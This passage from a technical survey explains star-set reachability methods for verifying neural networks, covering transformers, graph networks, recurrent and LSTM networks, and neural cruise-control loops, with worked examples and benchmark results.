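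One split makes a ReLU neuron exactly linear on each side, but splitting does not do this for the products in attention, so exact mode has no counterpart there. Splitting can still prove a property that holds with some margin, but the number of pieces may become very large when many products need splitting.

Other representations avoid the convexity problem. A polynomial zonotope, which CORA's developers have used for neural networks, allows powers and products of its variables, so it can represent 1 − t² exactly. However, finding the range of such a set is no longer a linear program.

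### Why softmax bounds are loose

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting weights never exceed 1, but bounding these steps separately can give an upper bound well above 1. Suppose an attention head has two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each exponential lies between 0.37 and 2.72, so their sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the largest exponential by the smallest sum gives an upper bound of 3.69 on each weight.

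A small change to the formula removes this error. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2, so p₁ lies between 0.119 and 0.881, which is its true range. The second weight, p₂, has the same range. If the verifier doesn't track how the two weights are related, both can be 0.881 at once, and a weighted average of two values equal to 1 could appear to reach 1.76 instead of 1. A star has an advantage here over an ordinary zonotope because it can store the linear constraint p₁ + p₂ = 1 directly.

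Even with better formulas, the verifier must still bound the weighted average. If the values are fixed and the scores vary independently, the highest and lowest averages occur when every score is at one end of its range, because raising one score always pulls the average towards that token's value. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves this subproblem exactly and uses the solution to tighten bounds on attention. In tests on small digit classifiers, standard bound propagation left most inputs unproved, and the tighter softmax bounds made it possible to prove most of those.

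The exactness does not extend to the whole transformer, because in a real attention head the scores depend on each other and the values vary along with them. The improvement could also help star-set tools, but they would still need rules for the products and have to solve linear programs over a growing star.

### The vision-transformer benchmark

The competition's vision-transformer benchmark comes from the α,β-CROWN team. It contains two small networks that sort 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories.

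| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 by 16 | 8 by 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Each network has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. In every instance, all 3,072 input values may change by up to 1/255 (one brightness level), and the tool has 100 seconds to prove that the classification stays the same.

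The team also made the networks easier to verify by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides each token's values by their standard deviation, which changes with the input, so it adds another division by an uncertain quantity. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers and is affine. A verifier that succeeds on this benchmark may still lack a rule for layer normalisation, which most ordinary transformers use.

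| Tool | Methods available | Reported proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Bounds with branch and bound | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation with branch and bound | 123 |
| Vibecheck | Several, including star sets | 111 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with bounds | 63 |
| n2v | Star sets, zonotopes, boxes and sampling | 20 |
| NNV | Star sets and sampling | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets | Did not enter |

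The results from Ladner and colleagues do not show which mode n2v used for its 20 proofs. The proofs might come from star sets, zonotopes or simple boxes, or from conformal inference, which does not give a full proof. The 20 instances are therefore weak evidence that star sets can handle attention. The same applies to Vibecheck's 111 instances.

NNV's lack of answers is easier to explain, because the tool has no star-set rule for attention. Its probabilistic mode could in principle analyse a transformer, but it produced no answers here either.

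ACT's perfect score is weak evidence of its precision. When the α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark, it removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so the remaining properties are hard to refute. Ladner and colleagues warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Attention is difficult for the leading tools too. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property but could not resolve 77 of the 200 transformer instances, even though those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN, because the team also removed images from the transformer benchmark that simple bound propagation could prove. Unlike star-set tools, α,β-CROWN can split the range of a product or an exponential when the first bounds are too loose, because its developers have extended branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions.

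A second benchmark, cGAN, contains networks that generate images of a road and estimate the distance to a vehicle. Some are convolutional and others include vision transformers. NNV and n2v proved none of the eight properties that α,β-CROWN proved, even though only five inputs vary, which should suit star sets. Attention may explain only some of these failures, because the convolutional networks are also large.

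### What NNV3 covers

Tumlin and colleagues state that NNV3 does not yet handle attention or autoregressive architectures, which generate each part of an output from the parts before it. They list transformers as future work and say this work has started, but they give no rule for attention.

One comparison of NNV with other tools covers ten categories of networks and applications, including recurrent networks, three-dimensional data and weight errors. NNV supports all ten. The comparison has no category for transformers, which α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support. NNV's claim to the broadest coverage therefore depends partly on the choice of categories.

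The coverage of network types is still unusually wide, mainly because many architectures combine operations that star sets already handle. Segmentation networks have to enlarge their internal images after shrinking them, often with transposed convolutions, and video networks use convolutions that also extend over time. Both kinds of convolution are affine. NNV can analyse a recurrent network by unrolling it.

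A neural ODE is a network that contains a differential equation describing how its internal values change continuously. If the equation is linear, its solution at any given time is an affine function of the starting values, so a star represents the set of solutions at that time exactly. If the equation is nonlinear, the verifier has to enclose the solutions in a larger set.

### Graph networks and power flow

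A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a model of an electricity grid, the nodes can be the points where power lines meet, and the edges can be the lines. Each node has a set of numbers called features, which each layer updates using the features of the node's neighbours.

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a typical layer computes

H′ = ReLU(AHW).

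Each row of H holds the features of one node, W contains trained weights, and the matrix A describes how strongly each node influences its neighbours. The graph determines A, so A stays fixed when the features vary. AHW is therefore an affine function of H, and a star can pass through it exactly. Attention also mixes information between tokens, but it computes the mixing weights from the tokens, so its equivalent of A depends on H. This brings back the product of uncertain quantities.

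NNV3's set for graphs, GraphStar, keeps the graph fixed and lets both node and edge features vary. The GINE architecture adds edge features to the neighbours' features before applying ReLU, so the rule for affine layers still covers the addition. Verifying a network that multiplied an uncertain edge feature by an uncertain node feature would require an approximation.

Tumlin and colleagues tested GraphStar on power flow, the problem of finding the voltages in a grid from the power that enters and leaves it. Engineers can train a graph network to replace a slower numerical solver, but the network's errors could have serious consequences. They used the IEEE 24-bus system, a standard model of a grid with 24 nodes, and tested three architectures: GCN, GINE and SAGE, which also combines the features of neighbouring nodes.

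Each architecture was tested on ten versions of the grid's data, with the active and reactive power varied at the nodes. The largest allowed change ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. NNV then checked whether the predicted voltage at each node stayed within its limits. Success was measured as the share of nodes for which NNV could prove this, and the rest were either violations or unknown. The same property and settings worked for all three architectures.

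The experiment shows that one set representation can work for several kinds of graph network. It is weaker evidence about scale, because real transmission grids can have thousands of nodes. It also covers only a fixed grid. A power line failure would change A, so the engineer would need a separate analysis for each possible failure.

Graph networks can also be verified without star sets. CORA analyses graph convolutional networks with polynomial zonotopes, and other researchers have rewritten graph networks as ordinary feedforward networks for the solver-based verifier Marabou. This rewriting works whenever the graph is fixed, so a verifier's lack of graph support is not necessarily a mathematical limit. NNV makes graph networks easier to verify and handles uncertainty in both nodes and edges.

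### From vision transformers to language models

Star-set tools have verified networks that process language, but in the best-known examples they don't verify the transformer. In the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, a transformer called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

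The benchmark has two datasets, one covering users who ask whether they are talking to a machine and the other covering medical questions. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, ran them through Sentence-BERT and drew the smallest box around the outputs. A proof shows that the classifier gives the desired answer everywhere in that box. If someone words the question in a new way, Sentence-BERT may place it outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

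For whole language models, zonotopes are the closest alternative to star sets. For example, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses them to certify fairness by enclosing the output of each layer in turn and checking the final zonotope against an unsafe set. Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also develop NeuralSAT, proposed a representation for large GPT models in *ZonoGPT* (2026). According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have addressed transformer verification "only sparingly so far".

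*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. The aim is to show that the highest-scoring next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and computing how all their scores respond to the input would take too much work. The method therefore builds a zonotope for a limited number of scores, which share the same variables so that common changes cancel out.

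With changes of up to 0.002 and a safety factor of 2, which widens the bounds, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A factor of 1.5 raised the rate to 54%, but some of the certificates were wrong. No errors appeared with a factor of 2 in 150 tests on GPT-2 and 300 on a smaller model, BERT-tiny. However, tests cannot prove that a factor of 2 is always enough, so the method does not offer the same guarantee as a sound verifier. The certificates also cover only one token, and a change of this size in the numbers may not correspond to any change of words.

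A direct star-set analysis of GPT-2 on a text of 100 tokens would need about 93 million predicate variables if each product in the attention calculation added one. Each token attends to itself and the tokens before it, which makes 5,050 pairs. GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, so each of its 12 blocks needs 768 products per pair to compute the attention scores and another 768 to apply the attention weights. The star would have about 19,000 times as many variables as the largest one in StarV's VGG-16 tests. A verifier could use one variable to bound many products together, but the bounds would be looser.

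Winninger (2025) studied a closely related representation, the hybrid constrained zonotope. Linear constraints on its weights let it represent any shape that a star can, and binary variables let it represent several such shapes at once. Existing methods find the range of these sets with mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time and is impractical for large models. Winninger developed polynomial-time approximations but warned that they may be too loose, and concluded that the representation needs further work before it can verify large language models.

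## Recurrent networks: loops inside the network

The internal state that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next, called the hidden state, suits it to speech, sensor readings and other data in which earlier values affect how to interpret later ones. At step t, a simple recurrent layer computes

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the new input and hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state. The weights W, U and b stay the same at every step. Star sets can already handle affine functions and ReLU, so a verifier can follow this loop for any fixed number of steps. But the analysis grows with every step, and a proof for 20 steps does not cover 21.

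### Following the loop step by step

RNSVerify, an earlier tool, unrolls the loop into a feedforward network and gives that to a mixed-integer solver. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) avoid building this long network. They represent the hidden state as a star. At each step, they combine it with a star for the new input by a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each star. The verifier adds the two centres, puts the generators side by side and keeps both lists of inequalities, which gives another star without solving an LP. It then applies ReLU as in a feedforward network, in exact, approximate or relaxed mode.

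Tran and colleagues say their method works without unrolling. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) say that the 2025 version by Choi and colleagues unrolls the layers incrementally. The two descriptions differ mostly in wording. The verifier never builds the unrolled network, but it still passes the star through the layer once per step, and the user has to choose at which step to stop.

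Take a network with one hidden number, h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), where x can be anything from 0 to 1 at each step and h starts at 0. If αₜ stands for the input at step t, the star method gives:

| Step | Hidden state | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5α₁ + α₂ | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25α₁ + 0.5α₂ + α₃ | 1.75 |
| t | t terms | 2 − 2/2ᵗ |

The ReLU never splits the star here because its input is never negative, but each step still adds a predicate variable. Each bound also holds for only one sequence length. For example, the requirement h ≤ 1.9 holds for the first four steps but fails at the fifth, where h can reach 1.9375.

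Splits appear if the weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5. An active neuron, one with a positive output, can become active or inactive at the next step, so exact mode splits its star. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so its next input is x, which is never negative, and its star does not split. The number of stars goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two, and reaches 10,946 at step 20.

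In general, suppose that q input values vary at each step, and that the network has n hidden neurons and p outputs. After T steps the star method needs:

| | Exact mode | Approximate mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Up to 2ᵀⁿ⁺ᵖ | 1 |
| Predicate variables per star | Tq | Up to T(q + n) + p |

New uncertainty enters a recurrent network at every step. In exact mode, each star for a network with 40 inputs therefore has 800 variables after 20 steps, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

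The Minkowski sum also assumes that each input is independent of the earlier ones. Suppose x is unknown but constant in the network with weight −0.5. The second hidden state is then ReLU(x − 0.5x), which is at most 0.5, but the Minkowski sum gives an upper bound of 1 because it allows x to be 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. A sensor with a constant offset would cause this kind of error. A star could avoid it by using the same predicate variable at every step, but the 2023 algorithm creates new ones each time.

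### Experiments on small networks

Tran and colleagues first tested exact mode on a small network with one recurrent layer, using an eight-core desktop computer. As inputs, they used 25 lists of 40 random numbers, each repeated at every step. Each number could change by up to 0.01 at each step, and the verifier had to show that the final classification stayed the same.

| Steps | Robust inputs out of 25 | Stars for input 24 | Seconds for input 24 |
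|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 16 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 19 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 13 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

The four star counts for input 24 belong to the same number sequence as those in the example with weight −0.5, perhaps for the same reason. If the time kept growing at the rate seen between 15 and 20 steps, 30 steps would take about 41 hours. Ten of the 25 inputs were far easier, needing only one star and at most 0.03 seconds each at 20 steps. On average, exact mode was about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps.

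A network that is robust at one sequence length may not be robust at another. The network was robust on input 2 at 5, 15 and 20 steps but not at 10, and on input 8 at 10, 15 and 20 steps but not at 5. An engineer who expects sequences of different lengths therefore has to check each length.

Tran and colleagues then ran the approximate and relaxed modes on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network has one or two recurrent layers with two to eight neurons in total, followed by five layers of 32 ReLU neurons and an output layer. They compared the results with those of RnnVerify, a 2020 tool by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz that uses invariants. The table shows how many of 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, and the average time in seconds. The fully relaxed mode computes the neuron bounds without solving any LPs.

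| Recurrent neurons | Approximate | Time | Fully relaxed | Time | RnnVerify | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 0.08 | 23 | 0.05 | 25 | 4.98 |
| 2 + 2 | 9 | 91.68 | 6 | 0.28 | 25 | 8.31 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.13 | 24 | 0.05 | 12 | 150.75 |
| 4 + 2 | 18 | 14.28 | 15 | 0.33 | 15 | 14.07 |
| 4 + 4 | 21 | 509.02 | 12 | 0.43 | 8 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 17 | 10.60 | 9 | 0.07 | 2 | 14.37 |

The approximate method's speed relative to earlier tools depends heavily on the network. The paper's abstract describes it as 100 to 5,000 times faster, but the table shows that it was about 195 times slower than RnnVerify on the network with 4 + 4 neurons. It did prove more inputs robust. Its time on that network rose from 0.07 seconds at five steps to 509 seconds at 20. Skipping half of the LPs did not reliably help. At 15 steps, it raised the time from 70 to 114 seconds and reduced the number of inputs proved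 robust from 25 to 17, probably because looser bounds made more neurons look unstable.

RnnVerify's results are doubtful. Its developers reported that the small network was robust on all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20 steps, but exact star sets found violations on 12 of those inputs at 20 steps. RnnVerify still reported all 25 as robust when Tran and colleagues let each value change by up to 1, a hundred times the original amount. Either some of its proofs are wrong or the two tools were checking different properties. In both cases, the number of inputs it proves robust is a poor baseline for judging the precision of star sets.

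These experiments show that star sets can analyse a recurrent network, but they provide little evidence about realistic speech recognition. The networks have very few recurrent neurons, and the inputs are random numbers rather than recordings. Speech systems often read about 100 short frames per second, so 20 steps would cover only a fifth of a second.

Approximation errors are a problem for other methods too. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* describes how they accumulate through the recurrent connections in bound propagation, which then fails to certify robust inputs. It proposes splitting the ranges that include zero, so that ReLU can be represented exactly on each part. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the exact reachable set as a single hybrid zonotope. This replaces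 a long list of stars but leaves the difficult choices to the solver that checks the set.

### Invariants and sequences of any length

An invariant can cover sequences of every length. For h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), the interval [0, 2] is an invariant, because a state inside it can never leave. If h is at most 2 and x is at most 1, then 0.5h + x is also at most 2, and ReLU never returns a negative number. The network starts at 0, so h stays between 0 and 2 however long the sequence is.

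To find this interval, a verifier can try [0, b] with b unknown. The largest possible next state, 0.5b + 1, must not exceed b, so b must be at least 2. The interval [0, 1.9] fails because a state of 1.9 can lead to 1.95. In the version with weight −0.5, [0, 1] is an invariant, so a single check replaces an analysis that needs 10,946 stars for just 20 steps.

A star-set verifier already has the operations for such a check. It can take the proposed invariant as its star for the hidden state, run one step, and solve an LP for each inequality to see whether the new states satisfy it. Finding a suitable invariant is harder. Tran and colleagues call their reachable set an invariant, but they compute it for a finite number of steps, so it does not cover longer sequences.

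RnnVerify looks for bounds on each hidden number, and these bounds may depend on time. It replaces the loop with extra inputs that can take any value within the bounds. This gives a feedforward network whose size doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. An SMT solver then checks the property on this network. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, RnnVerify tries to refine them.

Bounds that depend on time can help when no fixed interval works. In the network h′ = ReLU(h + x), with x between 0 and 1, the state can grow by 1 at every step. The bound hₜ ≤ t is easy to prove, because hₜ₋₁ ≤ t − 1 implies hₜ ≤ t. It shows that h is at most 20 for sequences of up to 20 steps, but it gives no single limit for sequences of every length.

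Invariants usually trade precision for this coverage. Suppose two hidden numbers, h and g, both start at 0 and follow the rule with weight 0.5 on the same inputs, so they are always equal. A verifier that bounds each separately can show only that both lie in [0, 2], so it cannot rule out a difference of 2. A star represents both as the same function of the α variables, which immediately proves that they are equal at any chosen step. An invariant could also include the condition h = g, but the verifier would have to find it.

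A failed invariant proof is also hard to interpret, because the check may fail at a state that satisfies the proposed bounds but that the network can never reach. The failure then does not provide a real violating sequence, and the verifier often has to return "unknown". Exact star sets, by contrast, give a definite answer for the chosen sequence length and can construct every violating sequence.

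Another approach replaces the network with a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Newcomb and Ochoa's method learns such an automaton from the network's behaviour, uses statistical tests to look for violations, and checks each violation on the original network. If a violation is false, the method corrects the automaton. Statistical tests can miss rare violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

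### Gated networks

Many practical recurrent networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use gates to control what they remember. Each unit has a memory cell c as well as a hidden state h, and updates them by

c′ = f × c + i × g and h′ = o × tanh(c′).

The forget gate f, input gate i and output gate o are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, and the candidate value g is a hyperbolic tangent with values between −1 and 1. All four depend on the new input and the previous hidden state, so the update multiplies uncertain quantities together, as attention does. Star sets can therefore only approximate the update.

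The formulas keep h between −1 and 1, which gives one invariant. This is rarely enough to prove robustness, since a useful classifier gives different answers in different parts of that range. The memory cell c can grow much larger. If f never exceeds 0.9, c stays between −10 and 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If f can reach 0.99, the same argument only shows that c stays between −100 and 100.

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends NNV to LSTMs that classify sound. Its stars represent a whole sequence as an array, with one row per feature and one column per time step. StarV supports LSTMs as well as GRUs, a simpler type of gated network. It encloses the product of a gate and the value it multiplies as one curved surface, instead of approximating each function separately. It also removes redundant generators and can reduce the number of predicate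 variables, which loosens the bounds.

In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues tested one LSTM and one GRU that classify handwritten digits, using sequences of two steps. The StarV version that computes neuron bounds by solving linear programs proved the most cases. The bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA proved as many for small input changes but fewer for larger ones. POPQORN, an older method for recurrent networks, was the least precise. The results favour star sets on precision, but two steps are too few to show how quickly the errors build up.

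Solver-based methods face a similar limit on length. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a method that encodes an LSTM's update equations as constraints for an SMT solver. It searches for violations by bounded model checking, which covers a fixed number of steps.

### Sequences of different lengths

A star-set verifier can check several sequence lengths in one analysis. When it analyzes a 20-step sequence, it computes the hidden states for all shorter sequences too, so it can compute and check the output at each of those steps. This takes more computation than checking only the last output but much less than running 20 separate analyses.

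*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) applies NNV to time series of variable length. According to Tumlin and colleagues, earlier versions of NNV required a fixed length for recurrent models, but NNV3 lets the length vary within a bounded range. The user must still set a maximum length. In Tumlin and colleagues' comparison of 16 tools, only three support recurrent networks, and only NNV supports variable-length ones. Their evaluation includes no variable-length experiment, so it does not show how computation grows with the range.

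### Models that read their own output

When an autoregressive model outputs a number, feeding that number back in is much like ordinary recurrence. A network could forecast tomorrow's temperature, then use that forecast to predict the day after. If the network has only affine layers and ReLUs, a star-set verifier can feed the output star back in and keep the same predicate variables. In principle, this works for any fixed number of forecasts.

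Language models are harder to verify because each choice of token can split the input set, and the branches multiply. If any of three tokens could be chosen at each step, 20 steps could produce about 3.5 billion different texts. With GPT-2's full vocabulary, even two steps allow about 2.5 billion.

The verifier does not need to split the set if it can prove that the same token scores highest for every input in it. If it can prove this at every step, all those inputs produce the same text, and verification takes one pass per token. However, the bounds must be tight enough at every step, and two tokens with close scores at a single step are enough to create a branch. Many systems also choose tokens at random, so the verifier would need to treat the random choices as further inputs.

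NNV3 does not support autoregressive models, and StarV's developers list language models as future work. The criticism of star-set tools still applies to autoregressive loops, even when the text length is fixed.

### What can be decided without a length limit

For a ReLU network and a fixed number of steps, exact mode always gives an answer if it has enough time and memory. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can do this for every recurrent ReLU network, because such a network can imitate a general computer.

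A counter machine is a simple model of a general computer. It has a list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it is not. It then selects the next instruction. With suitable encoding, a counter machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

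A recurrent network can store each counter c in one neuron and use another neuron s for each instruction, with s = 1 for the current instruction and s = 0 for the others. For a whole number c, ReLU(1 − c) is 1 if c is zero and 0 otherwise. The expression

ReLU(s + ReLU(1 − c) − 1)

is therefore 1 only if the instruction is current and its counter is zero. The network can use values like this one to select the next instruction and update the counters. If a verifier could always decide whether the neuron for "stop" ever becomes 1, it could also decide whether the machine stops, which is impossible.

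Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine even if every neuron's value stays between 0 and 1, so bounding the values does not remove the problem. These results assume unlimited numerical precision. A network on a real computer has a finite number of states, so the question is decidable in principle, but even ten 32-bit hidden values allow up to 2³²⁰ states.

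The theorem applies to recurrent networks in general, and a particular network can still be easy to verify. The example with weight 0.5 had a one-line proof using the interval [0, 2]. Star-set verifiers can handle recurrent networks when the sequence has a known maximum length, although the published tests cover only small networks. Current star-set tools cannot handle sequences with no maximum length, because they do not search for the invariants that such a proof needs.

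## Adaptive cruise control: a loop between network and vehicle

In a closed loop, feedback to the network passes through a physical system, whereas a recurrent network feeds its own state back to itself. A common small example of a closed loop is adaptive cruise control, in which a car (the ego vehicle) keeps to a set speed but slows when it gets too close to the car ahead (the lead vehicle). Star-set tools can follow this loop for a few seconds, most easily when the vehicle equations are linear.

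### The vehicles and the requirement

Tran and colleagues used cruise control to demonstrate closed-loop verification in their 2020 paper on NNV. The state consists of six numbers: the position x, speed v and acceleration γ of each vehicle. With a dot for the rate of change, each vehicle follows

ẋ = v, v̇ = γ, γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv².

Here a is the commanded acceleration, which the real acceleration approaches with a lag of about half a second. The last term stands for friction, with μ = 0.0001. Setting μ to zero makes the model linear.

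The controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons, and it issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) list the inputs for a controller of this size: the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego vehicle's speed, the distance between the vehicles and their relative speed.

At the start the ego vehicle travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s, between 59 and 62 metres behind the lead vehicle. The lead driver then brakes with a command of −5 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance must satisfy

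x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 metres, so the ego vehicle starts with a margin of 6 to 10 metres. If it held its speed and the lead vehicle started at 29 m/s, the gap would shrink to about 4 metres within the five seconds, so the controller has to brake. The required distance includes a generous buffer, so a violation does not necessarily mean a crash.

### One control step

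The verifier starts with a star for the six state variables and converts it into a star for the network's inputs. The conversion is exact because the distance and relative speed are differences between state variables, and the set speed and time gap are constants. The verifier then passes the input star through the network as usual to get a star for the command a.

The verifier now has to combine the state with the command. In the linear model, the command stays constant for 0.1 seconds, and the ego vehicle's new acceleration and speed are approximately

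- γ_new = 0.819γ + 0.181a
- v_new = v + 0.0906γ + 0.0094a

The position follows a similar formula. Both the old state and the command are affine functions of the same predicate variables α, so the verifier can substitute one into the other. If the state is c + Vα, the command is d + Wα and the vehicle equations are x_new = Ax + Ba, the new state is

(Ac + Bd) + (AV + BW)α.

The result is another star, in which each command is still paired with its state. The verifier checks the distance requirement with a linear program and uses the new star as the input to the next step.

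In exact mode, each unstable neuron can split the star, and the pieces carry over to the next step. If every step split each star in two, there would be about 10¹⁵ stars after 50 steps. NNV's approximate mode avoids this growth by enclosing all the stars in a single box at the end of each step. This mode keeps the link between state and command within the step, but the box discards any link between the state variables, such as a faster car having travelled further.

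### Results for the two vehicle models

Tran and colleagues divided the range of the lead vehicle's initial speed into 1 m/s intervals and used a desktop computer to run the approximate mode on each.

| Lead vehicle's initial speed (m/s) | Linear model | Seconds | Nonlinear model | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | Safe | 9.6 | Unsafe | 346.6 |
| 28–29 | Safe | 9.5 | Unsafe | 277.5 |
| 27–28 | Safe | 9.8 | Unsafe | 289.7 |
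| 26–27 | Unsafe | 17.8 | Unsafe | 315.6 |
| 25–26 | Unsafe | 19.2 | Unsafe | 305.6 |
| 24–25 | Unsafe | 18.1 | Unsafe | 372.0 |

When the approximate set violated the requirement, NNV simulated the system from 1,000 random starting states and reported "unsafe" only if one of them led to a real violation. For the linear model, exact mode can also construct the full set of starting states that lead to a violation.

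The nonlinear analysis took about 23 times as long as the linear one. A star cannot represent the v² term exactly, so NNV uses stars only for the network and passes the vehicle equations to CORA, which encloses their solutions in zonotopes.

Tran and colleagues call the nonlinear results surprising and suggest that the controller performs worse because it was trained on the linear model. This is a risk for any controller trained in simulation, but friction seems too weak to be the whole explanation. At 30 m/s, friction reduces a vehicle's acceleration by at most 0.045 m/s², which changes its position by about half a metre over five seconds. Either the network reacts sharply to tiny changes or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

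StarV can also analyse closed loops, but only with linear vehicle models. Users can assign a truncated normal distribution to the starting states, and the tool computes the probability of a violation. Tran and colleagues describe it as the only tool that can compute this probability for timing requirements in systems such as cruise control and emergency braking.

### Why errors build up when the link is lost

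A system with one state variable shows why the link between state and command matters. Its next state is x′ = x − u, where the controller sets u = 0.5x and x starts anywhere in [0, 1].

Substituting the command gives x′ = 0.5x, so the next state lies in [0, 0.5]. A star gives this result because x and u share a predicate variable. A verifier that keeps only the two ranges, x in [0, 1] and u in [0, 0.5], must also allow for x = 0 with u = 0.5 and x = 1 with u = 0, combinations the controller never produces. It therefore computes a wider range for x′, [−0.5, 1].

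The next step starts from this wider range, so the error compounds:

| Step | With the link | Width | Without the link | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | [−0.5, 1] | 1.5 |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | 0.25 | [−1, 1.25] | 2.25 |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | 0.125 | [−1.625, 1.75] | 3.375 |
| 10 | [0, 0.001] | 0.001 | about [−29, 29] | 57.7 |

The true range halves at each step, while the computed range grows by half. After 50 steps, the length of the cruise-control analysis, the computed range would be more than 600 million wide. The controller stabilises the system, but the computed range does not reflect this because the verifier treats the command as an independent disturbance.

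Early closed-loop methods had this problem. The thesis *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) describes one that computed the network's outputs precisely as polyhedra, then used their convex hull as the input to the vehicle or other plant. The resulting error could accumulate quickly when the set of starting states was large.

Other methods can also keep the link between the state and the network's command. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses bound propagation to find two affine functions of the state, one that bounds the command from below and one that bounds it from above. The method then substitutes these functions into the equations of motion and optimises over the current set of states. For the example above, both functions would be 0.5x, which gives the exact range. The method was about 150 times faster than an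 earlier one based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation, and it also gave tighter bounds once the set of starting states was split.

The boxes in NNV's approximate mode cause a different error, which can occur only with two or more state variables. For example, suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square centred on the origin. The rotated square is a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. After eight such steps, with a new box drawn each time, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. The effect on cruise control depends on the controller. For the three safe speed ranges, the boxes stayed small enough for the proofs to succeed.

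### Splitting the starting set

When the computed set is too large, the verifier can divide the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each separately. In the example without the link, splitting [0, 1] into k equal pieces reduces the width after one step from 1.5 to 0.5 + 1/k. With ten pieces the width is 0.6, close to the true width of 0.5. But the range for each piece still grows by half at every step, so after enough steps the computed set again becomes too large.

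Splitting also requires much more computation as the number of state variables grows. The 2020 cruise-control case has four uncertain starting values, two positions and two speeds, so dividing each into ten parts would require 10,000 analyses. These can run in parallel, and Tran and colleagues' split by speed also shows which starting conditions are safe.

A successful analysis covers only the chosen period, here five seconds, and does not rule out a later violation. In the three cases that NNV proved safe, the lead vehicle is still braking when the period ends and is moving at between 4.5 and 7.5 m/s.

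### Closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural-network controllers. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them. NNV was one of five tools in 2025, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had become slightly faster on some benchmarks. NNV did not take part in 2026, although its developers helped to organise the category. The four remaining tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, do not rely on star sets.

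CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, with zonotopes for the network. Polynomials can follow curved motion more closely than a star can. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes, but it assumes the controller reacts continuously rather than at fixed time steps, so it analyses slightly different systems.

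The table gives times in seconds for some of the 12 benchmarks. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Unknown | – |
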